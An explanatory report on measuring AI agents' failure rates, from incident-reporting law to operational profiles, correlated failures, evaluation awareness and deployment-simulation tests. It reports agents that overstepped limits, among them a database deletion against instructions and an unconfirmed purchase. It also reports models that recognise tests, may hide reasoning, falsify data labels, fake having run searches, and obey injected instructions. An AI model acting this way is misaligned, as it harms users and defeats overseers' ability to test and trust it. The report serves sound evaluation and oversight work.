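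Article 73 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Its reporting duty therefore seems to have little practical effect before then.

Digital Policy Alert's summary of serious incidents covers deaths, serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and severe, permanent damage to the operation of critical infrastructure. Article 73 generally gives a provider up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

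Reports normally go to national authorities. Under the amendment, they go to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should help authorities identify harmful patterns. The Commission had not published the final guidance as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

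Many existing systems may never have to meet the logging rules. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the December 2027 requirements cover a system already on the market only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially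 greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit for reporting.

The shop probably has none of these duties. Refund handling is not one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, the shop doesn't develop frontier models, and a misdirected $80 refund is far from a serious incident. So it can set its own retention periods, within the limits of data protection law and the accounting rules for its payments.

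## Does a good test record predict behaviour in use?

An agent can pass a careful test and still do badly with customers. In 2025, Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues point out that both agents had been judged capable in internal assessments. The simplest explanation is that testers and users ask for different things.

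### The mix of requests

The shop has already used its operational profile, or mix of requests, to weight the agent's failure rates. The software engineer John Musa described the method in 1993. Musa (1999) illustrates it with a telephone system called Fone Follower, for which three operations account for half of all use: answered voice calls without a pager (18%), unanswered ones (17%) and fax calls (15%). A tester can estimate how often the system fails in use by giving each operation the same share of the trials as it has of use.

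Suppose the refund agent handles 99% of common requests correctly but only 60% of rare ones. If a share r of requests are rare, its failure rate is:

1% × (1 − r) + 40% × r = 1% + 39% × r

| Share of requests that are rare | Failure rate | Share of failures that come from rare requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 29% |
| 5% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 82% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 98% |

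Two testers could report failure rates of 1.4% and 20.5% for the same agent, and both would be right about their own mix of tasks.

A good test result can change the mix of requests the agent receives. If the shop's staff begin to pass on the awkward cases they used to handle themselves, the share of rare requests may rise from 1% to 10%. The failure rate then rises from 1.4% to 4.9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Halving the failures on common requests would then reduce the rate only to about 4.5%, while halving them on rare requests would reduce it to 2.9%.

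Musa's definition requires a complete set of operations. The designers of a telephone system can list every operation, but customers can ask a chat agent for almost anything. If the shop reads 300 random requests and finds none about gift cards, such requests could still make up 1% of the total, by the rule of three. An agent that always gets them wrong would have a failure rate up to one percentage point higher than the shop's estimate.

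The profile also holds only if users don't look for failures. A fraudster who finds a fault that one customer in a million would run into by accident may trigger it thousands of times. Testers therefore have to measure resistance to attack separately and take repeated attempts into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra.

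### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose many shops use copies of one model, and together the copies handle 10,000 requests a day and fail on 1% of them on average. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 a day, and almost always between 70 and 130. But the average would also be 1% if the copies made no errors on 99 days out of 100 and failed on all 10,000 requests on the remaining day.

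Real cases will usually be less extreme. A courier might reword its status messages, causing the model to misread "damaged in transit" as "delivered". Every shop that uses both the courier and the model would then start refusing valid refund claims on the same morning.

If a system behaves badly on one day in 100, a test run on a single day has a 99% chance of missing a bad day, however many trials it includes. The tester would need trials on 299 different days to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

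Shared causes also weaken backups. The shop might have two agents judge each refund and pay only when both approve. If each wrongly approves 1% of requests and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of requests. In nuclear engineering, the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backup. With a beta factor of 10%, both agents would be wrong on about 0.11% of requests (0.1% from shared causes and 0.008% by coincidence), about eleven times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

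Two copies of the same model could easily have a higher beta factor than that. Using models from different companies should help, but models from six providers all made the same mistake in the circuit-board task. The shop can check for shared failures by giving both agents the same 1,000 requests. If each fails 50, coincidence would produce two or three joint failures. Twenty would strongly suggest that the second agent adds less protection than its own failure rate implies.

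Agents that can exchange messages may fail together even when they receive different requests, as about 700 did in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since tested whether an agent with a browsing task would obey improper instructions on a simulated message board, such as a request to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in use. But the result does mean that a single message could mislead a large share of the agents that read it.

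### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests than in use, running more trials reduces the effect of chance on the result but does not reduce that difference.

For example, suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 2% of real sessions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of trials as tests. Of 1,000 trials, only about ten show how it behaves with customers. It has an 82% chance of passing all 1,000, and the shop would then claim a failure rate of at most 0.3%. The ten trials it didn't recognise support only a claim that the rate is at most 26%.

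The 99% is realistic for standard tests, at least as a measure of what a model can recognise when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the full records of trials and real conversations and asked it which were tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the trials in every category they tried, from mathematics problems to attempts to provoke deception. It also wrongly identified 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

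A model that can identify a test when someone asks may not think about it while working. Researchers therefore also look for signs that a model raises the possibility itself, usually by searching its written reasoning:

| Model | Setting | Share of trials with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's tests, 2025 | About 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tests for reward hacking and scheming | 1.2% to 26.8% |
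| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests and effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | 50.6% |

The rates for different developers' models are not comparable, because the tests and the definitions of awareness differ. The figure for Sonnet 4.5, for instance, counts occasions when the model called out the tester or refused to answer. Within Apollo's tests, though, the rate is much higher for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted on the blog thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

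Anthropic studied whether Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, researchers suppressed the internal patterns that seemed to represent suspicious or artificial situations. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Because the researchers changed the model's internal state themselves, this is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a comparison of aware and unaware trials would be.

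Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show that even a large number of trials may provide little evidence about a model's alignment. In a simulated research job, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, which by the usual calculation supports a failure rate of at most about 0.26%. But Apollo, which had three days for testing, concluded that because the model so often recognised that it was being tested, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

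Measuring test awareness from written reasoning may also undercount it. Transformer notes that Astra writes out less of its thinking than earlier models, so the true rate could be higher. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra may be choosing not to mention that it recognises a test, and points out that it solves more security problems than GPT-5.6 Sol with far fewer tokens. Astra could be using fewer tokens because it hides some of its reasoning or because it needs fewer steps, so the difference doesn't establish that it is concealing anything.

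Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When Astra wasn't told whether the internet was off limits, it attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 samples. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has worked out that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute was still investigating this, and noted that in earlier security incidents other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

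A tester therefore can't correct for the agent's awareness of being tested by adding a margin to the failure rate, because she doesn't know whether the measured rate is too high or too low. For the refund agent, this problem is probably greatest for rules it could follow but might skip, such as the identity check. An agent that misreads an order number is unlikely to read it better because it suspects a test.

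### Tests built from real use

Building the test from real conversations would give it the right mix of requests and fewer cues that it is a test. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared the predicted failure rates with those observed after release.

Their method starts with a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. After the release, the same grader checks real replies from the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

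The main comparison was for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their software after the model came out. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the predictions got the direction right 84% of the time. For some kinds of misbehaviour, they could also compare the new method with OpenAI's older tests, which were built from prompts that had caused trouble before. On those, the new method was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

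For GPT-5.4, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours and less accurate for nine, and its average score was no better. It did better on the behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting eight of those 11 more accurately than the simpler forecast. Developers most need to know about these behaviours, but they can't tell in advance which ones will change that much.

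The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 21 times higher, at 35.2. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form. Evidently, though, a simulation can find a kind of failure even when it is badly wrong about how common it is. When they applied the method in hindsight to GPT-5.1, the model in which calculator hacking first appeared, they found that it would have revealed the behaviour before release.

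To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own real conversations again inside the simulation. A perfect simulation would have produced matching rates, but the rates often differed, probably because the software that generated the replies differed from the live service. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so old conversations were a reasonable guide to new ones. OpenAI says it has since fixed the software difference.

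Agents with tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and databases that have since changed. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair of one real and one simulated, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the additional material, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

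Real conversations also made the test less recognisable, but not always by as much. For GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. When OpenAI later simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's trials contained signs of awareness, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. (Several models had produced those records, so the last comparison mixes differences between models with differences between test and use.)

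In the same simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer. Awareness expressed in the models' writing therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, though awareness they didn't write down still could.

These comparisons have limits. The same grader produced the predicted and the observed rates, so any kind of failure it always misses would be absent from both, and the forecast would look accurate. The main study left out business customers and conversations with attachments. It also predicted misbehaviour, not whether a model did its task correctly, so its results don't show how well a simulation would forecast the shop's wrong refunds. And a simulation of one million conversations will usually miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations.

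Outsiders also can't test on users' private conversations, because companies don't share them. Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but would be a poor basis for choosing a supplier.

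The refund agent is easier to simulate than a general coding agent because the shop can restore its own order database to the moment of each past request. Before switching models, the shop could replay 500 randomly chosen conversations with the new model and record the failure rate it expects in use. A month after the switch, staff could check 500 live conversations by the same rules to measure how often the agent actually fails. If the two rates differ by more than chance would explain, the replay test did not predict the agent's failure rate accurately.

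### Counting failures in use

The strongest evidence of how a system behaves in use is a record of that use which counts both the failures and the occasions for failure. Self-driving cars are the clearest case because their operators count miles. As described earlier, Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about fifty over the same distance.

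Chance alone can't explain the difference, even with only three crashes. The long-run average for the same distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or 83% to 99% fewer than the human benchmark. The benchmark is easier to dispute, and Koopman's warning that companies may choose a flattering one applies here. But even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's cars would still have had about 88% fewer of these crashes. Minor collisions are harder to compare because human drivers often don't report them. The result also holds only for its own operational profile, meaning the roads and conditions in which the cars drove.

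Public records of AI failures usually lack a measure of use, like miles driven for cars. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, largely from news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news articles for incidents. Both can reveal a kind of failure that a tester hadn't thought of, and one well-described incident is enough to write a regression test. But neither can show how often a system fails, because journalists report only some failures and nobody knows how many times people used the system without trouble.

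NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has the same limitation, even though it is far older and receives detailed, confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and other professionals. Reporting is voluntary, and pilots who report an unintentional violation can avoid some penalties, so mistakes that carry a penalty may be over-represented. Investigators use the reports to find hazards, such as two aircraft with confusingly similar call signs, without having to know how common they are.

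To turn a count of reports into a failure rate, an analyst needs two more numbers:

failure rate = reports / (number of uses × share of failures that people report)

Suppose a database holds 200 failure reports about a system that people have used 10 million times. If they report one failure in ten, the system has failed 2,000 times, a rate of 0.02%. If they report one in 1,000, it has failed 200,000 times, a rate of 2%. A rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that the system is failing more often. If reports double while use triples, and people are as likely to report a failure as before, the failure rate has fallen by a third.

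The shop can estimate the share of wrong decisions that customers don't report. Suppose it handles 100,000 refund requests in a year and receives 120 complaints about wrong decisions. Staff then check 500 randomly chosen requests and find ten wrong decisions, or 2%. That implies about 2,000 wrong decisions in the year, of which customers complained about 6%. With only ten failures in the sample, the true error rate could be between about 1% and 3.6%. The share that customers report will also vary with the kind of mistake, because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain.

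For outsiders to do the same calculation, a developer would have to publish how many times people used each version of the system and for what kinds of task. It would also have to publish how it defined and looked for failures, and what share of them a check of random sessions suggests it missed. Legal duties to report serious incidents will produce more reports, but outsiders can't calculate failure rates from them without these figures. Among AI developers, Williams and colleagues come closest to providing what is needed. They found 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations, which is a true rate because they graded a sample of ordinary conversations instead of waiting for complaints. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that rate without access to some of those conversations.
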